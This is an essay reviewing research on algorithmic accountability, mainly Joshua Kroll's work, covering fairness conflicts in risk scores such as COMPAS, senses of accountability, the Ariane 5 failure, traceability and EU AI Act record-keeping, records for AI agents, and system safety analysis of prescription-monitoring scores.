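An auditor also has to decide what to measure, and Kim pointed out that reasonable measures can conflict. Suppose a program predicts who will violate parole, and 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women later do. In both groups, it flags 80% of the violators and 20% of everyone else, so its error rates are equal. It therefore flags 50 men, of whom 40 violate parole, and 32 women, of whom 16 do. A flag is correct 80% of the time for men but only 50% of the time for women. As long as the two groups violate parole at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise all of these figures.

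The argument over the COMPAS risk score was partly about what counts as fair. ProPublica audited the score and found more false alarms for black arrestees. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that different definitions of fairness were incompatible and pointed to a measure that showed no bias.

Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, attributed some of the bitterness of that debate to people using one word for different things. Lawyers often look for decisions made on forbidden grounds, while computer scientists tend to treat fairness as a mathematical property of an allocation. Philosophers disagree among themselves. A utilitarian might call a scoring program fair if it achieved the best overall balance of correct results against errors. John Rawls accepted departures from equality only if they left the worst-off better off than strict equality would. Others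 ask only whether the same procedure applied to everyone, which is close to procedural regularity.

The paper calls fairness an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people agree on its broad outline but not on what it requires. It therefore offers questions to help people from different fields work out which meaning they are using, rather than choosing a definition. These questions can prevent arguments that arise only because people mean different things by the word. They would not have ended the argument over COMPAS, because even people who define their terms carefully must still decide which errors matter more.

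### Agreeing on who must answer

Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, proposed that people who cannot agree in advance on what is fair may still agree on a process for judging particular cases. Courts already do this with vague laws. American copyright law, for example, permits "fair use", and judges decide what that covers case by case.

Kroll treats accountability as a relationship in which one party must answer to another for certain outcomes and may face consequences. Setting up that relationship means deciding who answers to whom, and for what. Oversight is the part of governance in which a designated authority reviews evidence and imposes consequences. His chapter distinguishes three senses of "accountability".

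The simplest is record-keeping, which gives an overseer a faithful account of what a system did. Records alone do not make anyone answerable.

Accountability can also mean responsibility, which people may bear because they caused an outcome, were at fault for it or had a duty. Even the cause can be hard to find. One program for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk, although doctors knew they were in more danger. The program had learned from the results of patients at a hospital that automatically sent those with asthma to intensive care, where closer treatment improved their results. A perfect log of the program's calculations would not have revealed this cause. Kroll adds that the responsible party must be a person or an organisation, because software cannot bear blame.

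The broadest sense of accountability is normative fidelity, or how closely a system's behaviour matches the social, legal and moral norms that apply to it. A credit score might predict defaults accurately and withstand a lawsuit, yet still lead to a distribution of loans that society considers wrong.

Liability is a debt owed to someone who has suffered harm. A company can pay compensation without explaining what went wrong, and someone can have a duty without having to answer to a particular person for it. Kroll thinks transparency is useful mainly when it helps someone hold others to account.

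### The loss of Ariane 5

Kroll tests these distinctions on the first Ariane 5 rocket, which the European Space Agency launched on 4 June 1996. After 37 seconds, the backup copy of one piece of its software crashed while trying to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The active copy was doing the same calculation and failed almost immediately afterwards. The guidance software then treated the resulting bad data as a change of course and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, aerodynamic forces tore off its boosters, and it destroyed itself. The rocket and the satellites on board had cost about $370 million.

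The software that crashed served no purpose after liftoff. Engineers had left it running in case of a short launch delay and reused its code from Ariane 4. To save computing resources, the earlier team had chosen not to protect the conversion against numbers that were too large. Programmers, designers, testers and managers could all have caught the problem, but each group concentrated on its own part. The inquiry board spread responsibility among them, and nobody held any individual or team directly responsible.

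The investigators had enough evidence to trace the cause, so record-keeping was not the main problem. Liability was also clear, since the agency had to bear the loss. But nobody was clearly responsible for making sure the reused code suited the new rocket. Kroll thinks clearer lines of responsibility would probably have led someone to demand more simulation and testing before launch. This is plausible but hard to prove, because a manager with that duty might have trusted the old code too. He also notes that the agency as a whole answered for the failure, and that engineering practice changed significantly. An organisation can therefore learn from a failure without singling out one person.

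Ariane 5 is an easier case than a credit score or a bail decision, because everyone agreed that the rocket should not have exploded. The inquiry only had to find out why it did. The case supports Kroll's advice to assign responsibilities clearly, but it doesn't test whether answerability works when people disagree about what counts as failure.

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how hard it is to find who is to blame when many people contribute to a system, which is known as the problem of "many hands". In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), she, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues argue that machine learning makes this problem worse, because different people choose the data, design the model, train it and monitor it. A small firm may also adapt a model that a large company trained for general use, and each can blame the other if the result discriminates.

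Cooper and colleagues also object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it makes software accountable instead of its makers and operators. This is a fair criticism of the 2017 article's title but a weaker one of Kroll's position, since in his chapter he assigns responsibility only to people and organisations.

Their warning about mathematical guarantees poses a more serious problem for his earlier work. If engineers show that a tumour detector is 94% accurate, they may excuse every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%, even though people chose to accept that error rate. A lender could misuse a fairness proof in the same way, by citing the property it had proved in response to every complaint. To prevent this, an overseer must be free to ask whether the lender proved the right property.

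### Leaving fairness to an overseer

Kroll's proposal leaves the overseer to decide what is fair. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that accountability is mainly a way to check whether people have met a standard, and cannot supply the standard. For example, officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are highly accountable to their superiors. He still thinks accountability is useful before people agree on standards, because it can expose obvious wrongs and help people find new problems.

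Handing the decision to an overseer still helps, because an overseer can consider the facts of a real case. Kroll notes that a series of such decisions can build up a policy nobody could have written at the start. In the COMPAS dispute, a court could have decided whether wrongly labelling someone as dangerous was worse than missing a person who would reoffend. Its ruling would have guided later designers, but it would have come too late for the defendants the tool had already scored.

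People must also accept the overseer, and those who expect to lose may not. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorise it but poorly to the people its projects affect. *Odd Numbers*, an article in Real Life by Frank Pasquale, the law professor who had defended transparency, raises a similar concern about algorithmic accountability research, though it doesn't discuss Kroll. Pasquale argues that when companies answer mainly to engineers, the remedy tends to be more data and a more accurate system, while a company that answers to the public may have to explain why the system should exist at all. For example, making facial recognition work better on black faces reduces errors, but it also helps the police watch black communities. Kroll's framework can address this question only if the overseer can forbid a system as well as correct it.

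A weak overseer is harder to deal with. Cooper and colleagues say that technology companies have unprecedented influence over regulation, and the 2025 order on disparate impact shows that a government can also tell its own agencies to limit enforcement. Kroll's main safeguard is evidence that outsiders can check, so that an overseer cannot easily approve false records. He also suggests that some systems should be directly accountable to the people they assess. These measures make a cover-up harder, but they cannot force a regulator to act.

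Cooper and colleagues include journalists and advocacy groups among those who may demand answers. They also favour strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if nobody can prove fault. This would help victims when so many people are involved that blame is hard to assign, or when a regulator does nothing. It works best for injuries that courts already recognise. A court hearing a claim that a credit score was unfair would still have to decide what fairness required.

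## Traceability and safety engineering

To judge whether a lender proved the right property, an overseer has to find out how the lender chose it. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs cannot show this, because they start from a rule that has already been written. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll looked for the missing evidence in traceability, a principle that governments had begun to include in their AI policies. The US Defense Department, for example, adopted it as one of five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The JAIC Rolls Out DoD's Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

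Kroll defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. He compares how AI principles and other policy documents from around the world describe traceability, and derives requirements for software from them. He then matches those requirements to existing tools and procedures, and finds that practitioners lack some that they would need. He also uses traceability to work out how, when and why transparency helps to hold someone accountable.

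### What a complete log leaves out

In December 2020, Stanford's hospital system used a points formula to ration its first COVID-19 vaccines. Kroll describes the result in *Why AI is just automation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. The formula gave much more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of catching the virus. It therefore put senior staff ahead of younger nurses and doctors who were treating patients, and only five of the hospital's 1,300 residents (doctors in training) were included in the first group.

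Suppose the hospital had logged every calculation, including each person's details, points and place in the queue. Anyone could reproduce the queue by running the formula again, and the hospital could explain to a resident that being young had lowered their score. But none of this would show why the designers chose those weights, whether they had thought about residents at all, or who approved the formula. To learn that, an overseer would need drafts, test results, meeting records and the names of the people who signed off.

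*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between records *from* a system, such as logs, and records *about* it, such as risk assessments and design notes. Kroll listed both kinds in a 2020 talk, *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted developers to keep their requirements and test criteria, operators to log inputs and decisions, and someone to monitor performance after release.

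Records of purpose can also reveal that an organisation is solving the wrong problem. In the same talk, Kroll noted that courts can get more defendants to appear by sending them reminders or paying their fares. A court that had recorded higher attendance as its goal might therefore decide that it didn't need a computer system.

Design records would not have been enough at Stanford, because the team in charge left most of the fault in place even after learning of it. When staff complained, the team reviewed the queue and added only two more residents, while hundreds of senior staff working from home kept their places.

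### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires both kinds of record from providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 12 requires automatic logging, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a way for regulators to verify that a system operated in line with its intended purpose. Other articles require providers to document how they developed the system, what its limitations are, and how they checked it for bias. These documents come closer to Kroll's idea of traceability than the logs do, although a provider can describe a design without giving the real reasons for it.

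These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, quotes the EU's explanation that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

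Mahale also points out that people affected by certain high-risk decisions have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, but that for another 16 months the Act won't require providers to keep the logs and documents that could support one. Kroll's worry that a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation is particularly relevant in that period, because a person who doubts an explanation may have no records to check it against.

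### Records for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search engines and databases. Its behaviour depends on the model version, the instructions, the tools and the settings, and a developer can change any of these without editing the source code. It can therefore be hard to tell exactly which system a test result applies to.

In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) asked whether companies' records could justify releasing such a system. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or to run models and agents. None recorded by default a hash of the whole combination of model, instructions, tools and settings. Such a hash would change if anyone altered any part. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 gave the combination a version number instead, but such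 a label can end up attached to the wrong combination. In one real release process that Azarang describes, the field that should have identified the tested system was empty in all 14 records of test evidence, and none of the company's own checks detected this.

Azarang uses "traceability" more narrowly than Kroll, to mean links between things such as a requirement and a test. Azarang adds "justifiability", a check that blocks a release if the evidence belongs to a different version or the approval doesn't cover what the company is about to release. Kroll's definition covers the reasons for building a system, but not when missing records should stop a release.

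Mahale asked what an agent's records must contain for an investigator to work out which step caused a decision. The paper uses an invented agent with four steps. The second step retrieves a value that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The fourth step acts on that value, copying it nine times out of ten and choosing the opposite otherwise. The other two steps have no effect. The outcome is the average of the values from the second and fourth steps.

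An investigator might resample the choice made at one step, rerun all the later steps, and measure the average change in the outcome. This method gives the useless first step exactly the same effect as the crucial retrieval, because rerunning the agent from the first step also reruns the retrieval.

The investigator can avoid this by reusing the original random numbers for the later steps, which gives both useless steps an effect of exactly zero. But the retrieval also scores zero in the one run in ten where the fourth step did the opposite of what it retrieved. In such a run, changing the retrieved value from 1 to 0 changes the action from 0 to 1, and the average stays at one half.

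Mahale concludes that the records must include the random numbers behind each step, so that an investigator can tell when a zero is misleading. An ordinary log of the agent's actions would not contain these numbers. Mahale has published a plan to test the idea on a real system but has not yet run the experiment.

Azarang starts from engineering standards and software supply chain security, and Mahale from the AI Act and the statistics of cause and effect. Neither paper sets out to extend Kroll's work. Chappidi and colleagues do cite Kroll, and describe his traceability approach as one of the few that cover a system's whole history.

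Records may also have to trace a decision across companies. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes research on "decision provenance" by Singh, Cobbe and Norval, who argue that accountability requires following data across technical and organisational boundaries as well as inspecting a model. It adds that earlier research had not mapped where this tracing fails in a large platform's recommendation system.

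### AI as automation

Records help people reconstruct what happened, usually after someone has been harmed. For prevention, Kroll turned to the methods engineers use for aircraft and power plants. He thinks they suit AI because he sees it as the latest form of automation. In the Brookings commentary, he defines automation as moving a task from a person to technology, which means someone has to settle on a rule for doing it, even if a program learns that rule from data. Bureaucracies run on rules too, so Kroll recommends similar safeguards, such as appeals, exceptions and outside review. But software applies a bad rule faster and to more people than officials can, and it has little ability to detect cases that the rule doesn't fit.

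Kroll wrote in the commentary that the harms of such systems "are not hypothetical future evils" but urgent problems, and gave the example of algorithms that disproportionately denied kidney transplants to Black patients. In his 2020 talk, he said AI would generally look "more like autopilot than Commander Data", the android in *Star Trek*. Autopilots have their own dangers, because a few people supervise a great deal of work, get less practice at doing it themselves, and may be there only to take the blame when something goes wrong.

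In *Enhancing Cybersecurity via Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Kroll, Michael and Thaw warned security specialists not to treat every possible threat as plausible, but added that AI can make attacks practical that once took too much work. They also wrote that people can delegate authority to a machine but not responsibility. An overseer must therefore be able to trace what led a system to act and determine whether an insider or an attacker had manipulated it. Kroll appears to have published nothing on superintelligence or on AI systems escaping human control.

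The autopilot comparison fits a credit score or a vaccine formula better than it fits an agent that chooses its own steps. Azarang writes about software teams in which agents produce most of the code and people approve the releases. Kroll's concern about supervisors who are out of practice applies at least as strongly to these teams.

### Finding hazards before they cause harm

System safety engineering treats harm as a failure of control across a system of people, software and organisation. Its advocates argue that making each part more reliable does not make the system safe, because parts that work as intended can still interact in harmful ways. They often cite the failure of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused code that had worked well on the earlier rocket.

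The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems. Kroll and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School tried it on the programmes that US states use to monitor prescriptions for addictive drugs. They first reported the work in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022), and *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) added a second case, on facial recognition in criminal justice. They found that 27 of the 51 programmes (one for each state and the District of Columbia) relied on a machine-learning score of a patient's risk of misusing drugs. Doctors and pharmacists check the score before they write or fill a prescription.

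The method starts from the harm and works back to its causes:

- **Losses.** The team lists the outcomes that the people involved cannot accept. For a prescription programme, one would be a patient's death from an overdose.
- **Hazards.** These are states of the system that could lead to a loss. A patient in severe pain who cannot get supervised treatment would be in such a state.
- **Control structure.** The team draws a map of who controls what, and what feedback they get. A doctor controls a prescription, for example, and learns about the patient partly from the score.
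- **Unsafe control actions.** For each action on the map, the team asks whether it could create a hazard to take it, to leave it out, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to do too much or too little of it. A doctor might refuse a drug that a patient needs, or cut the dose too sharply.

The team then works out how each unsafe action could happen. A doctor might refuse the drug because the score was wrong, or because the doctor trusted a high score over the patient. The method identifies what needs better control but doesn't specify how to achieve it, so the states could change the score, monitor refusals or train doctors.

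Jatho and colleagues found that states wanted the prescription programmes to reduce addiction and prevent overdoses, but the developers had designed the score to minimise "diversion", the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. This makes sense only if reducing diversion saves lives, and they concluded that it could have the opposite effect. A patient whom doctors turn away might, for instance, buy something more dangerous on the street. Testing the score's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because a score could predict diversion perfectly and still contribute to more deaths.

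The method also produces some of the records that traceability requires. The analysis links each unsafe action to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so a later reviewer can see why the designers added a safeguard.

The team had no access to a real scoring system or its data, and worked from public manuals, legal documents and research that had recreated similar models. The team says that the results depend heavily on who takes part, and that including a sociologist helped with both cases. Only one team analysed each case, so the study cannot show how much the method contributed. A critic who read the state manuals closely might have noticed the mismatch between overdoses and diversion without the method.

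### What practitioners made of it

Kroll and Jatho also worked on *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Smart and colleagues, 2022), a study of whether companies would use such methods. The researchers interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they handled social and ethical risks. They then asked for first reactions to STPA and to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older technique in which engineers list the ways each part or step could fail and what would follow. The paper describes current practice as disjointed and inconsistent, and concludes that the two methods could give that practice a suitable structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace of work.

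First reactions to a method cannot show that it prevents harm. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023) applied both techniques to text-to-image models, examining how developers process the data, how they combine the model with others, and how people use it. The techniques revealed hazards at these stages even though they were not designed for social and ethical risks. The analysis was partial and carried out by researchers, and it didn't test whether a company would act on the results. In 2025, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* still described formal risk-management methods and standards for machine learning as something to be developed.

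### Advice to the Navy

Kroll and Berzins (2022) examined the same problem for naval aviation in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Verification needs a specification. In machine learning, the closest equivalent is the training data together with the goal that developers trained the program to pursue, but neither defines what the program should do in a new situation. Kroll and Berzins therefore ask what an engineer should verify the program against.

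Their partial answer is to limit what a system may do and prove that anything within the limits is safe. For example, a drone might choose its own route as long as separate software kept it out of certain airspace. They warn that such a proof depends on assumptions that are hard to check and may stop being true. They also expect systems to perform worse in the field than in tests, because no dataset covers everything that can happen. In saying this, they concede an important difference between machine learning and conventional flight software. Kroll had passed over that difference in 2018, when he offered aircraft as proof that complex systems can come with robust guarantees.

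Kroll and Berzins also advise against relying on a human supervisor to catch mistakes. Supervisors misunderstand what mode a machine is in, stop paying attention after too many alarms, and lose skills they no longer practise. Kroll and Berzins consider these problems manageable if human factors specialists help design the system. They read the Defense Department's traceability principle as calling for a review of both a system's results and the individual and organisational decisions that shaped it. They also argue that unreliable AI could deprive the military of the advantage it hoped to gain.

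### When records become paperwork

Engineers in other fields have tried to keep this kind of record for decades, with mixed results. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes a company that did not maintain the links between its main requirements, its code and its tests. Maintaining them took a lot of effort, and the company's newer, faster way of working left less time for documentation. The company kept operating without them, and the paper suggests that researchers may have overstated the need for such links. *ReqToCode* (2026) cites a survey of 55 practitioners, many of whom still saw traceability as costly manual work. The links usually sit in a separate database, so a programmer can delete the code that meets a requirement without triggering a warning.

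*ReqToCode* proposes building the links into the code itself, so that they change with it. Azarang would have software block a release when the evidence doesn't match, which gives a company a practical reason to keep its records accurate. Both ideas work for facts that a computer can compare. A computer can check that an approval came after the test and covered the right version, but as Azarang acknowledges, this doesn't show whether the approver thought about the decision or just clicked a button.

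People also change their behaviour when they know someone is keeping records. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that some employees resisted record-keeping imposed on them for accountability. The researchers criticise earlier work, including Kroll's, for concentrating on what records should contain and neglecting how record-keeping affects an organisation. Records can also become a form of surveillance. For example, a company that must justify the software it uses to enforce office attendance may end up storing more data on when each worker entered the building.

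In his 2020 talk, Kroll advised producing evidence "where it is needed and to whom it is needed", which is a reason not to record everything. Hazard analysis can help an organisation decide what to keep. For example, a state that had identified that wrongly refused prescriptions could lead to overdose deaths would have a reason to record refusals and track what happened to those patients. It would still need someone with the time to read the records and the authority to change the score.
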